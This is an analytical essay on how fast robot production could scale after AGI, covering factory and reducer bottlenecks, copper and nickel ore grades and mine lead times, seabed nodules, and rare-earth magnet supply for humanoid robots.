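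Companies might start moving towards automation and heavy industry before AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition. A country that already makes a large share of the world's machines and metals would also start closer to the ideal mix than the United States would.

People might not notice any abundance in the first few years. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Underused factories would raise production, and factory employment might grow.

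Some observers expect a slower start for more ordinary reasons. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* points out that Waymo's self-driving cars basically work, but the company will still need years to build enough of them and get approval to run them. Waymo is one company hiring human workers to enter an existing taxi market, so its pace is weak evidence of what governments and investors would do if a machine could replace almost any worker. But it shows that years can pass between a working product and a large industry. Binder's model begins after any such delay.

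### Making the first robots

Binder's model has about 20 million robots after roughly four years at emergency utilisation. Looking at actual robot factories and their suppliers can help show whether anyone could make that many. Denain and Rivière used output in 2025 and its trend since 2022 to estimate how fast production could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
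|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest but the least informative, because going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is easy and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Four-legged machines have a larger market in inspection and security, so Denain and Rivière put more trust in the ten-month doubling time for those machines.

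They then looked at how demand shocks such as wars have affected the production of other complicated goods. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during mobilisation. Annual growth in tank output rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold in the United States and from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold in the Soviet Union. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American and European production of artillery shells went from almost no growth to growing 1.7-fold a year.

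In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. If growth in robot production rose by a similar factor, output of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months, and output of four-legged robots every five to eight. The range excludes small piloted drones, whose worldwide growth rose less, from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year. It also excludes American synthetic rubber, whose growth rose more, though it still took four years to become an industry.

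Wartime examples may understate or overstate how quickly industry could expand after AGI. Machines that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth more to their makers than tanks were, but wartime governments could order car companies to stop making cars.

The first delay is building the factories. Denain and Rivière think that, with unlimited money, a new robot plant would take six to nine months to build in China, where 10 to 12 is usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. In the West, converting an existing car plant is quicker than building a new one. Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

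Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly twenty very large Tesla plants. Around 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, which is a small workforce for a major industry. The floor area is uncertain because it is based on a factory that the American company Agility designed to make 10,000 robots a year. They assume that the factory will reach 60% of this target, but it now makes only 150 to 500 a year. The twenty plants would also only assemble robots, so parts makers would need their own factories.

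Most of those parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Precision reducers, the compact gearboxes between a motor and a joint, are in the tightest supply. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers.

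Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which suit joints carrying heavy loads, and a typical humanoid uses six. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are often used in elbows, and a humanoid needs four. Present production of either type could therefore supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, but only if the makers of robotic arms and other machines gave up all their reducers. The next shortages would be in force sensors and precise position sensors, at about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

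More dexterous hands would tighten the limit. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 powered joints in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But robots in warehouses and simple factories can do many tasks with plain grippers, and better software often makes up for simpler hands.

Reducers are also much easier to make than computer chips. They need micrometre rather than nanometre precision and don't require clean rooms. Chinese companies are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum without any shock. With a shock, they think 10 to 30 times present output is plausible, which would mean doubling reducer production every seven to eleven months for three years. Reducers would therefore limit output in the first years but would not necessarily slow each later doubling.

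Considering both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots per year the world could be making by the end of 2030 after a shock at the end of 2027. For humanoids, they regard 1.5 to 3 million as clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million as plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Their central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million. Drone output could reach 100 to 200 million without hitting hard limits. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, so the humanoid figures reflect only about two years of rapid production.

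If output reached 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, the total a year later would be close to Binder's figure of 20 million. The two methods agree fairly well on the early robot numbers, but this agreement doesn't test Binder's figures for power plants or metals.

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary engineers and managers run everything. Their figures therefore describe how fast people could build the first generation of robots, not how fast a robot economy could copy itself. Once millions of capable robots existed, they could work night shifts, put up factories and make reducers, and output could rise faster than the study suggests. But in the first year or two there would be too few robots to make much difference.

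### Faster forecasts and the 2026 figures

Humanoid production has kept growing quickly in 2026. Manufacturers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, according to figures from the market research company Counterpoint reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That is about as many as Denain and Rivière estimate for the whole of 2025, and it brought the total for the first nine months to over 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure.

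Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three for the first half of the year: 19,100, 22,000 and, for Chinese companies alone, over 30,000. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a higher industry estimate. A twofold disagreement amounts to only six or seven months of growth at the current pace. How the robots are used matters more. Most of the third quarter's increase came from robots serving the public in parks, shops and similar places, and those sales are weak evidence of how many humanoids could do useful work in a factory.

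Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, gives a much larger number in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). He estimates that once robots can do many human jobs, converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 1,500 kg each, while a robot weighs about 80 kg. Even if conversion halved the total weight of output, the factories could make some 840 million robots a year.

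Weight is a poor measure of what a car factory could make. In *how quickly could robots scale up*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that a robot has many more motors and joints than a car, and that people would still want cars. Todd replied that converting only half the factories would still give half a billion robots. That is true if car factories can make the parts, but a billion humanoids a year, with six planetary reducers each, would need 6 billion reducers, or 2,000 times present annual production. Todd also passed on another reader's suggestion that the robots' batteries would take ten times the lithium the world now produces.

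Wartime growth rates don't support a five-year schedule either. One commenter suggested that output could rise tenfold a year for five years, and Todd replied that even wartime industry had not quite managed this. The third-quarter figures amount to about 64,000 humanoids a year. If output grew from there as fast as American tank production did during the war, it would reach a billion a year after about six and a half years. At the growth rate of fighter plane production, it would take more than nine years.

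In Todd's slower alternative, without car factories, the number of robots starts at 10,000 and doubles every year for seventeen years. Growth in 2026 has been faster, but from a very low level. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, so his five-year timeline might still be possible with AI in charge. Evidence from human-run industry points to a longer timeline.

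AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has the fastest schedule. In it, superintelligent AI arrives at the end of 2027. The United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive most rules, and by the end of 2028 they are making a million new robots a month. The scenario assumes that companies convert factories about five times faster than in the Second World War, an assumption its notes describe as very uncertain.

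The million robots a month in the scenario aren't necessarily all humanoids, and the world already makes several million simpler robots a month, counting vacuum cleaners and drones. If they were all humanoids, output would have to reach 12 million a year, doubling about every four months from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2028, compared with every six or seven months recently. *The robot revolution*, in The Week, reports that Elon Musk's target for Tesla is a million humanoids a year by 2030. The factories would also need 24 times the present supply of reducers within about a year of superintelligence arriving, unless AI designed robots that used fewer. Denain and Rivière think a similar increase might be possible in three years with human managers.

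The scenario's dates already look early to its writers. *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project released in July 2026, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments delay it. Delaying the robot schedule by the same two years or so would mean production reaches a million robots a month around the end of 2030. Humanoid output would then have to double about every seven months. That is close to its present pace, but it would be much harder to sustain at millions of robots than at thousands.

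AI 2027 also puts the doubling time of a self-sufficient robot economy at about a year, partly by comparing a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant probably weighs well under a million tons and produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. This comparison is weak evidence because, like any estimate based on factories alone, it leaves out the plant's suppliers.

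The writers expect the first doublings to take even less than a year, because a young robot economy could buy steel, parts and electricity from the human economy around it. Binder expects the first doubling to be the slowest. The two claims are compatible because the writers are describing the robot economy and Binder is describing total output. A small group of robot factories can double several times using what everyone else already produces, while the country's total output hardly changes. Once the robot economy is as large as the human one, it can no longer rely on outside purchases, and in the scenario it needs its own raw materials and energy.

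## Mining and declining ore grades

A robot economy that outgrows its suppliers needs its own mines. Too little metal in the ground, or too few mines open when it needs the metal, could limit its growth. In the early years, the shortage of open mines is the more serious limit.

### How much ore there is

Ore grade is the share of the ore that is the wanted metal. At a grade of 0.5%, about the average for copper today, miners must dig and crush 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper. At 0.25% they must handle 400 tonnes, which takes twice as many trucks, crushers and mills. Real tonnages are higher because mills lose some metal and miners must also move barren rock. The mill turns the crushed ore into a concentrate of about 30% copper whatever the ore grade, so smelting the concentrate takes no extra equipment.

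In an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal doubles when the ore grade halves. One study he cites covered 34 metals and found that energy use, including smelting, less than doubles when the grade halves. Another covered only mining and milling and found a steeper rise, because mills have to grind poor ore more finely to free the metal.

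Ore grades matter more for copper than for any other common metal. The average copper grade was about 2% in 1900. Binder estimates that miners have extracted 800 million tonnes of copper so far and that nearly all of it is still in use, so an economy twice the size would need roughly another 800 million. The table applies the same rule to larger economies and adds his estimates of how far ore grades would fall.

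| Size of economy | New copper needed (million tonnes) | Grade of the ore then being mined | Ore per tonne of copper (tonnes) | Mining capital per tonne, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 0.5% | 200 | 1.0× |
| 2× | 800 | 0.37% | 270 | 1.4× |
| 5× | 3,200 | 0.25% | 400 | 2.0× |
| 10× | 7,200 | 0.15% | 670 | 3.3× |

The last row is close to a grade below which energy use may rise sharply. The geologist Brian Skinner proposed in 1976 that scarce metals such as copper, nickel and zinc occur in two forms. A small part is in grains of distinct minerals, which a mill can separate from crushed rock. The rest is scattered atom by atom inside ordinary silicate minerals, and a plant could extract it only by chemically breaking down the whole rock. Skinner thought that little metal occurred at grades between the two. For copper, the boundary is thought to be at a grade of around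 0.1%, below which the energy needed per tonne would jump by an estimated 100 to 1,000 times. Binder accepts that his smooth scaling probably fails as grades approach that point.

There may not be enough copper for that much growth. *Copper* (Flanagan 2026), the US Geological Survey's latest summary, puts reserves, the ore that miners could profitably extract now, at 980 million tonnes. The Survey counted 1.5 billion tonnes still in the ground in known deposits in 2015, including those not yet worth mining, and estimated that undiscovered deposits hold another 3.5 billion. (Binder gives 2.1 billion for known deposits, but that includes 600 million tonnes already mined.) An economy five times as large would have to get more than half its new copper from undiscovered deposits, and one ten times as large would need more than the Survey's combined total of 5 billion tonnes.

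If each machine and building uses as much copper as today, there is enough copper for the economy to grow about sevenfold, or a little under three doublings. There may be more undiscovered ore than estimated, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring and many motors if designers accept bulkier parts. Without more ore or substitution, copper would run short within a few years of fast growth.

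Declining ore grades are less of a problem for iron and aluminium. Iron ore ranges only from about 30% to 65% iron, so even the poorest ore takes about twice as much digging as the best. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. Miners now get it from bauxite, but *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, 2026) describes the aluminium in clays and other rocks as "essentially inexhaustible", though too expensive to extract at today's prices. Neither metal has a Skinner barrier. Smelting aluminium takes a great deal of electricity, so aluminium supply depends more on power stations than on ore.

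Nickel is the least favourable of the four because only 1.7% of the world's nickel is in the richest tenth of its resources, compared with 15% to 20% for iron and zinc, so miners soon have to turn to poorer ore. The table combines Binder's estimates of mining capital with the Survey's figures for 2025, including those in Tuck's *Iron Ore* (2026) and Stewart's *Nickel* (2026).

| Metal | Mine output in 2025 (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Years of reserves at that output | Capital per tonne in a tenfold economy |
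|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron (metal content) | 1,600 | 87,000 | 54 | 1.4× |
| Aluminium (as bauxite) | 440 | 29,000 | 66 | 1.4× |
| Copper | 23 | 980 | 43 | 3.3× |
| Nickel | 3.9 | over 140 | 36 | 4.0× |

Reserves of iron, aluminium, copper and nickel would last decades at today's output. If output grew at 0.59 a year, the rate in Binder's main estimate, it would double every year or so and miners would exhaust all four reserves in five to six and a half years. Finding more ore would not add much time. Known iron deposits hold three times as much metal as the reserves, but at that growth rate the extra would last less than two years. What miners find after the good ore is gone matters more. For iron and aluminium, they would find somewhat poorer rock, but for copper and nickel they may reach the mineralogical barrier.

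### Why poorer ore has little effect on growth

In Binder's model, the capital needed per tonne of copper, nickel, lead and zinc rises two- to threefold over the first several doublings, and the capital needed per tonne of iron rises by about half. These increases lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, which adds little more than a week to each doubling. The effect is small because mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain behind new investment. Oil and gas depletion slows growth much more in his results.

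Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment per tonne, growth would fall only to 0.75. The decline is almost linear, and extending it to 100 times, the low end of the jump at Skinner's barrier if equipment needs rose as much as energy needs, suggests a loss of very roughly a fifth of the growth rate. At 1,000 times, an economy would do better to stop mining new copper.

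Mining costs have recently risen much faster than falling ore grades alone can explain. According to *Acid test* (2026), a news report on the latest minerals outlook from the International Energy Agency (IEA), copper grades have fallen by 40% since 1991, which by itself means moving about two-thirds more ore per tonne of copper. But the capital cost of expanding existing copper mines has risen by 65% since 2020, more than Binder allows for the whole first doubling. Wages, equipment prices and difficult sites may explain much of this increase, and cheap robot labour would reverse only part of it. Still, even a fivefold cost increase in his model would slow growth very little.

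### How long a new mine takes

Mines take far longer to open than factories. In *From Discovery to Delay*, a study for the data company S&P Global, Manalo (2026) finds that 203 mines now operating took an average of 14 years to go from discovery to production. For another 29 that have completed feasibility studies but not opened, the average is nearly 30 years. The average for all 232 is 16 years. *Acid test* gives about 17 years for copper.

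Manalo's 30-year figure is partly a forecast, because S&P Global estimated opening dates where owners had given none. The 14-year figure is probably too low, because the study covers only deposits found since 1990. A deposit found in 2010, for example, could join the operating group only if its mine opened within fifteen years.

S&P Global (2024) estimated that American mines take almost 29 years to develop, second only to Zambia's 34. Unopened projects also explain this much-quoted figure, which relies on assumptions about when they would open. A year later, S&P Global (2025) gave an American average of 19.1 years, compared with 15.5 worldwide.

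Construction takes up little of this time. A project usually goes through exploration, engineering studies, permitting, financing and construction in roughly that order, because each stage tends to cost more than the last and owners want to know the ore is good before they commit more money. A government in a hurry could run several stages at once if it accepted that some of the spending would be wasted.

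A robot buildout could skip most exploration at first, because miners already know of far more copper than the first doubling needs. Later doublings would depend on new finds, which have become rare. The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035* reports that miners found only 14 copper deposits in ten years, after finding 225 in the previous 23. AI can search old surveys for promising sites, but somebody still has to drill there and analyse the rock. Robots could drill many holes at once, which human crews rarely do because rigs and wages are expensive.

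AI could shorten the engineering studies most. A design that takes consultants a year might take AI days, though it would still need drill samples and tests of how the ore behaves in a mill. A government or a rich investor could provide financing almost immediately. Permits depend on public authorities, and Manalo names permit problems as the main cause of delay for mines due to start from 2026.

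Construction is harder to speed up. Crews have to bring in power, water and roads, then strip away the barren rock that covers the ore. Adding diggers speeds up work on an open pit until they get in each other's way, but only a few machines can work at the bottom of a deep shaft at once. The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona is a kilometre underground, so Manalo expects its construction to take longer than usual even after the permits arrive. Finally, operators have to run real ore through the new mill and adjust the equipment until it recovers enough metal.

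The Grasberg mine in Indonesia suggests how slow underground work can be even when a mine already has its mill, roads and workforce. A deadly mudflow struck it in September 2025. *Acid test* reports that the mine produced about half its 2024 volume last year and will probably not recover fully until 2028. Robots might save much of that time by working where people would be in danger, but they would still have to clear and support the tunnels.

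Indonesian nickel shows how fast mining can expand when conditions are favourable. The nickel lies near the surface, so miners need no deep shafts, and Chinese companies have invested heavily. Mining Technology's *Capacity additions to lift Indonesia’s nickel supply in 2026* (2026) credits the latest increase to mines including Weda Bay, Gag Island and Pomalaa. Stewart estimates that the country's output rose by 13% in 2025, to 2.6 million tonnes, a pace that would double it in just under six years. Miners could expand faster in a rush, since the nickel price was falling at the time, but this pace is about five times slower than the doubling in Binder's model.

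### What the wait does to growth

Once a robot economy is growing steadily, slow mine development does less harm than one would expect from these numbers. As with factories, planners can do the paperwork early at little cost, and they can do the drilling early too. The main cost is equipment sitting idle in an unfinished mine while the rest of the economy grows.

A pessimistic assumption is that this equipment is committed five years, on average, before any metal comes out. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the economy becomes 20 times larger over that time. Committing one machine at the start therefore reduces growth as much as committing 20 at the end, so the delay has the same effect as a twentyfold rise in the capital needed for mining. In Binder's results, a twentyfold rise for all metal mines lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.6, which matches the rate assumed here. The delay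 slows growth much more than poor ore does, but the economy still doubles in about 14 months, compared with about 10.5 without the delay.

The first doubling is different, because no mines would be under construction for it. Factories, power stations and the wiring between them need much more copper than the robots themselves. At Todd's figure of 80 kg each, 10 million humanoids would weigh 0.8 million tonnes, so even if they were solid copper they would take only about 3.5% of a year's copper output.

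Today's copper mines would produce about 92 million tonnes in the four years that Binder's transition model allows for a first doubling. Doubling everything that contains copper would take 800 million tonnes. But a robot economy could leave out most houses and consumer goods. Flanagan reports that 42% of copper products in the United States go into buildings, 23% into electrical and electronic goods and 7% into industrial machinery. If the world's existing copper is distributed similarly, doubling only the electrical goods and machinery would take 240 million tonnes, more than two and a half times what the mines would produce in that time.

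This is a rough estimate, since some electrical goods are televisions and some buildings are factories. But it suggests that copper mining would have to expand quickly before new mines could open. Binder's transition model is unlikely to show this problem because it uses a delay of about half a year for structures, which is reasonable for a factory but far too short for most mines. Either the first doubling takes longer than four years, or engineers find ways to use much less copper, or the metal comes from somewhere other than new mines.

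### Metal without new mines

The quickest extra supply would come from mines that closed because of low prices, since their pits and mills already exist. Australian nickel output fell by an estimated 54% in 2025 as companies mothballed mines, and in Minnesota one company idled all or part of two iron ore mines with a combined capacity of 10 million tonnes a year. But the quantities are small. Australia's lost nickel output is only about 1.4% of the world total.

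Working existing mines longer hours probably helps less than Binder assumes. His figure for current mining hours, 46 a week, comes from employment statistics and measures how long the average employee works, not how long mines run. Large mines commonly run day and night with several crews, so they have few idle hours for robots to fill. His fastest estimates, which assume nonstop operation, are therefore somewhat too fast.

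Expanding a working mine avoids exploration and much of the infrastructure a new mine needs, but it still requires stripping rock and building mills. It also no longer saves much money, since recent cost increases have made expansions about as expensive as new mines usually are. Barrick is enlarging its Lumwana copper mine in Zambia and aims to start production from the new pit in 2028. Projects in Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo have added almost 650,000 tonnes to the IEA's forecast of yearly copper supply for 2035, less than 3% of what the world mines now.

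Many expansions only replace mines that are running out. According to The Deep Dive, IEA figures from 2025 show copper output from existing and planned mines peaking at about 24 million tonnes around 2028 or 2029, then falling below 19 million by 2035. In its 2026 outlook, the IEA expects supply in 2035 to fall 25% short of demand, down from the 30% it forecast a year earlier. These forecasts leave out mines not yet planned, and a buildout would lead miners to plan many more. Still, miners would have to open new capacity just to keep output level.

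Tailings, the finely ground waste that mills leave behind, need no stripping or crushing. Old tailings can be fairly rich, because early mills processed better ore and recovered less of the metal. Tuck notes that companies can now extract iron ore from tailings ponds. Tailings hold little metal compared with what is in the ground, at least for nickel. Stewart puts tailings and other miscellaneous sources at 1% of the world's nickel resources.

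Recycling works well in an economy that grows slowly. The IEA expects the average recycling rate for the main energy minerals to rise from around 10% today to nearly 20% by 2040, and separately estimates that recycling could cut the need for new copper mines by 40% by 2050. But recycling would supply little of the material needed by an economy that doubles every year, because scrap comes from the much smaller economy of the past. If machines last ten years and the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, even perfect recycling of worn-out machines would meet less than 0.3% of current demand.

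Existing cars, cables and buildings contain a one-off stock of copper equal to about 35 years of mining. Breaking up old assets saves little time in Binder's transition model, but it could save more if copper were the main shortage. The model can't show this because its industry categories are too broad.

### Nodules on the seabed

Metals could also come from the deep ocean floor, where potato-sized polymetallic nodules rich in manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper lie loose. In the usual design, vehicles four to six kilometres down suck up the nodules and pump them through a pipe to a ship. Operators don't have to drill, blast or strip rock, so they could raise output mostly by adding ships and vehicles. If the method worked, seabed mining could grow about as fast as shipyards could build its equipment, which would suit a robot economy.

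The largest known field of seabed nodules, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific, holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel, nearly twice the reserves on land. Its 230 million tonnes of copper would help less, because they equal ten years of mining at the present rate but less than a third of the amount needed to double the world's copper.

Binder regards the obstacle to deep-sea mining as regulatory rather than technical, because the International Seabed Authority, the UN-backed body that governs mining in international waters, has not finished its rules. That may be too confident. Wieffering (2026), in *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa*, describes the industry as still experimental, and no company has begun commercial operations. Equipment that has worked in trials might break down often after months under deep-sea pressure, and repairs would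 be slow.

The legal position is changing quickly in the United States, which is issuing its own seabed mining permits for international waters under a domestic law. James (2026) objects in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* that this lets companies bypass UN protections. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is the furthest along. It expects a decision by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups sued in September over an earlier step in the process, arguing that officials had withheld studies the public had a right to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

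The US government held its first auction of deep-sea mining leases on 19 November 2026, offering two areas off American Samoa. The startup Wetstone, the only bidder, won both at the minimum price, $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Its 20-year leases allow it to survey the seabed, but it needs further environmental approval before it can mine. Three lawsuits seek to stop the sales, and three days before the auction a court ordered officials to examine the risk to endangered species more thoroughly.

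## Refining, rare-earth magnets and batteries

Seabed nodules and ore from new mines must be refined into pure metal before a robot factory can use them. Refining capacity can be scarcer than ore because deposits lie in many countries, while refineries cluster where they are cheapest to run. According to the IEA's July 2026 outlook, the leading country for each key energy mineral refined an average of 72% of world output in 2025, even excluding rare earths. That country is Indonesia for nickel and usually China for the rest. Refineries elsewhere cost 20% to 150% more to build and about 50% more to run, so companies build few of them.

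Copper is an exception. Smelters have expanded faster than mines, and smelters outside China used less than 70% of their capacity in 2025. Smelters compete so hard for concentrate that the benchmark fee for smelting it fell to zero in 2026. A robot buildout would run short of copper ore before it ran short of smelters.

The rare-earth shortage is in processing. Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals, four of which matter most for motors. Neodymium and praseodymium, alloyed with iron and boron, make the strongest permanent magnets in common use. Small additions of dysprosium or terbium keep these magnets strong when they get hot. The magnets supply a motor's magnetic field without using electricity, so the motor can be small and light, which matters in a robot arm that has to lift its own weight.

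### From ore to magnet

The IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* (2026) describes the steps from mining rare earths to using them in motors. At a hard-rock mine, machines crush the ore and separate out a concentrate of rare-earth minerals. Operators dissolve the concentrate, remove impurities and produce a powder containing a mixture of all the rare earths. Many ores also contain thorium and uranium, so plants that process them have to store radioactive waste.

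Separating the rare earths from one another is the hardest chemical step. In solvent extraction, operators mix an acidic, water-based solution of the metals with an oily solvent that takes up one metal slightly more readily than the next. Each stage improves the purity only a little. If each stage raised the ratio of two metals by 10%, going from 1:1 to 1,000:1 would take more than 70 stages. Real plants use dozens to hundreds of stages. Separating the heavy rare earths, which include dysprosium and terbium, can take up to 40 times as many stages as separating the light ones.

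The refinery turns the pure oxides into metal, usually by passing a current through molten salt. Another plant melts the metal with iron and boron, casts the alloy into thin flakes and mills them to a fine powder. A press squeezes the powder in a magnetic field so that the grains all point the same way, and a furnace sinters it, fusing the grains into a solid block. Workers cut the block into pieces, then coat and magnetise them. For motors that run hot, they may also coat the magnets with dysprosium or terbium and heat them so that the added metal spreads between the grains.

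China's lead is larger at later stages of this supply chain. The table shows its share of world output and the IEA's estimates of what other countries would need by 2035 to supply themselves.

| Step | China's share in 2024 | Share of other countries' 2035 demand that their existing plants could meet after planned expansion | Further growth needed to meet all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | about 50% | 2× |
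| Refining | 91% | 25% | 4× |
| Sintered magnets | 94% | well below 20% | 6× |

China's mining share understates its control of the heavy rare earths, because Myanmar, which mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, has long sent its ore to China for processing. Refining has begun to get less concentrated in China. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) notes that more rare-earth refining now happens elsewhere, though on a small scale.

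New mines and plants take years to develop. The IEA puts the average lead time of newly announced mines at around eight years. Australia first lent money for Iluka's Eneabba refinery in 2022, and four years later the IEA still listed it as a future project. Magnet plants in the United States and Estonia started up in 2025, but car makers and other safety-conscious customers test a new supplier's magnets at length before placing large orders.

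Much of the delay comes from equipment. Machines for making metal, alloy and magnets cost 5 to 12 times as much outside China and often take two to three times as long to arrive. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for spreading dysprosium between a magnet's grains. China has restricted exports of this kind of technology since December 2023.

Know-how is scarce too. Outside China, few people know how to sinter magnets to a precise specification, and refiners lack data on how different ores behave in solvent extraction. AI could help by planning thousands of small experiments and learning from all of them, but companies would still need to obtain presses and furnaces. Aclara Resources already works with a US national laboratory on AI models for its pilot separation plant in Virginia.

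### Why more dysprosium means more of everything

Miners cannot choose which rare earths they dig up. Cerium and lanthanum, used mainly in catalysts and glass polishing, make up nearly half of world rare-earth output by weight but very little of its value. The four magnet metals together make up about the same share of the weight and 96% of the value.

The problem is worst for dysprosium. If it makes up 1% of the rare earths in a deposit, producing another 1,000 tonnes of it would mean processing 100,000 tonnes of rare earths, about half of what the world produced in 2024. Tens of thousands of tonnes of that could be unwanted cerium and lanthanum. Dysprosium sales would then have to pay for mining and processing the rest, which puts investors off. A robot economy could store the surplus whatever its price, but it would still need the diggers, acid and tanks to mine and process it.

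Rare earths are easier to extract from some clays. Clays formed from weathered granite in southern China, Myanmar and Brazil hold a larger share of heavy rare earths, attached so loosely that a salt solution can wash them off. Miners do not have to crush the rock as they do in hard-rock projects, which need nearly twice the capital and three times the running costs. But the clays are often low-grade, miners recover less of the metal, and pumping chemicals into the ground can poison the water. The IEA is also less sure how far this kind of production can expand.

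### How many magnets robots need

Estimates of the magnet mass in a humanoid robot agree fairly well. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives 2 to 4 kg for a robot with more than 40 motors. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March* gives about 4 kg for an advanced model, and the company's later note, *First US humanoid pure play IPO*, implies slightly over 3 kg.

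World magnet output can be estimated from demand for the four magnet metals, which the IEA expects to grow by a third between 2024 and 2030, to just over 120,000 tonnes. Demand in 2024 was therefore about 90,000 tonnes. The IEA also equates 57,000 tonnes of magnets with 18,000 tonnes of these metals. At that ratio, 90,000 tonnes would make about 285,000 tonnes of magnets. The true figure is somewhat lower, because ceramics, screens and other products use some of the metal. If other countries make 6% of all magnets, as they do of sintered ones, their output is about 17,000 tonnes.

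| Humanoids made per year | Magnets needed at 2–4 kg each (tonnes) | Compared with world output | Compared with output outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,000–4,000 | 0.7–1.4% | 12–24% |
| 10 million | 20,000–40,000 | 7–14% | 1.2–2.4× |
| 100 million | 200,000–400,000 | 70–140% | 12–24× |

Rare-earth magnets are a mild constraint for the world as a whole, because building even 100 million humanoid robots a year would take only about one extra doubling of magnet output. But a country cut off from China would need more magnets to build just 10 million a year than all producers outside China combined now make.

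The table leaves out other machines, which currently use more magnets than humanoids do. Shanghai Metals Market's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* estimates that an industrial robot contains about 20 kg of magnets and that these robots will use 18,300 tonnes in 2026. At 3 kg each, this year's humanoids will use about 160 tonnes. Electric cars use 2 to 4 kg per motor.

If robot motors used the same magnets as high-performance electric cars, dysprosium would run short much sooner than neodymium. The IEA puts heavy rare earths at 8.5% to 11% of those magnets' weight, so 10 million robots with 3 kg of magnets each would need about 3,000 tonnes. Getting that much from the 1% deposit described above would mean processing 300,000 tonnes of rare earths, one and a half times current world output. Robot makers would have to keep their motors cool enough to need less dysprosium,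 or use a different kind of magnet.

Known reserves hold enough of the lighter rare earths for a very large expansion in magnet production. Elon Musk has talked of 10 billion robots by 2040. Ryan Castilloux of Adamas Intelligence told S&P Global that building that many would require the world to multiply its output of copper, lithium and magnets. At 3 kg of magnets per robot, they would use about a century of magnet production at today's rate, but the rare earths mined to make those magnets would be only about a quarter of known reserves.

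### Weaker magnets and motors without them

The simplest substitute is a neodymium magnet with little or no dysprosium or terbium. It keeps most of the performance as long as the motor stays cool, and the IEA describes such magnets as moving from pilot plants into commercial use. Switching to them removes the dependence on the scarcest metals, but manufacturers still need neodymium and magnet factories.

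Ferrite magnets, made from iron oxide ceramics, contain no rare earths. They are cheap and plentiful but only about a tenth as strong as neodymium magnets. Replacing 3 kg of neodymium magnets in an 80 kg robot would take roughly ten times the volume of ferrite, or about 20 kg, since ferrite is less dense. This would make the robot a fifth heavier, before counting the larger motor housings. Heavier limbs would also need stronger motors, which would add more weight.

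Some motors have no permanent magnets and create their field with electric current. The IEA reports that rare-earth motors use 20% to 40% less energy than ordinary ones, so an ordinary motor needs 25% to 67% more power for the same work. A walking robot with ordinary motors would need a bigger battery or more frequent charging. For a pump or conveyor bolted to the floor, the motor's extra weight hardly matters, and the added cost is mostly electricity.

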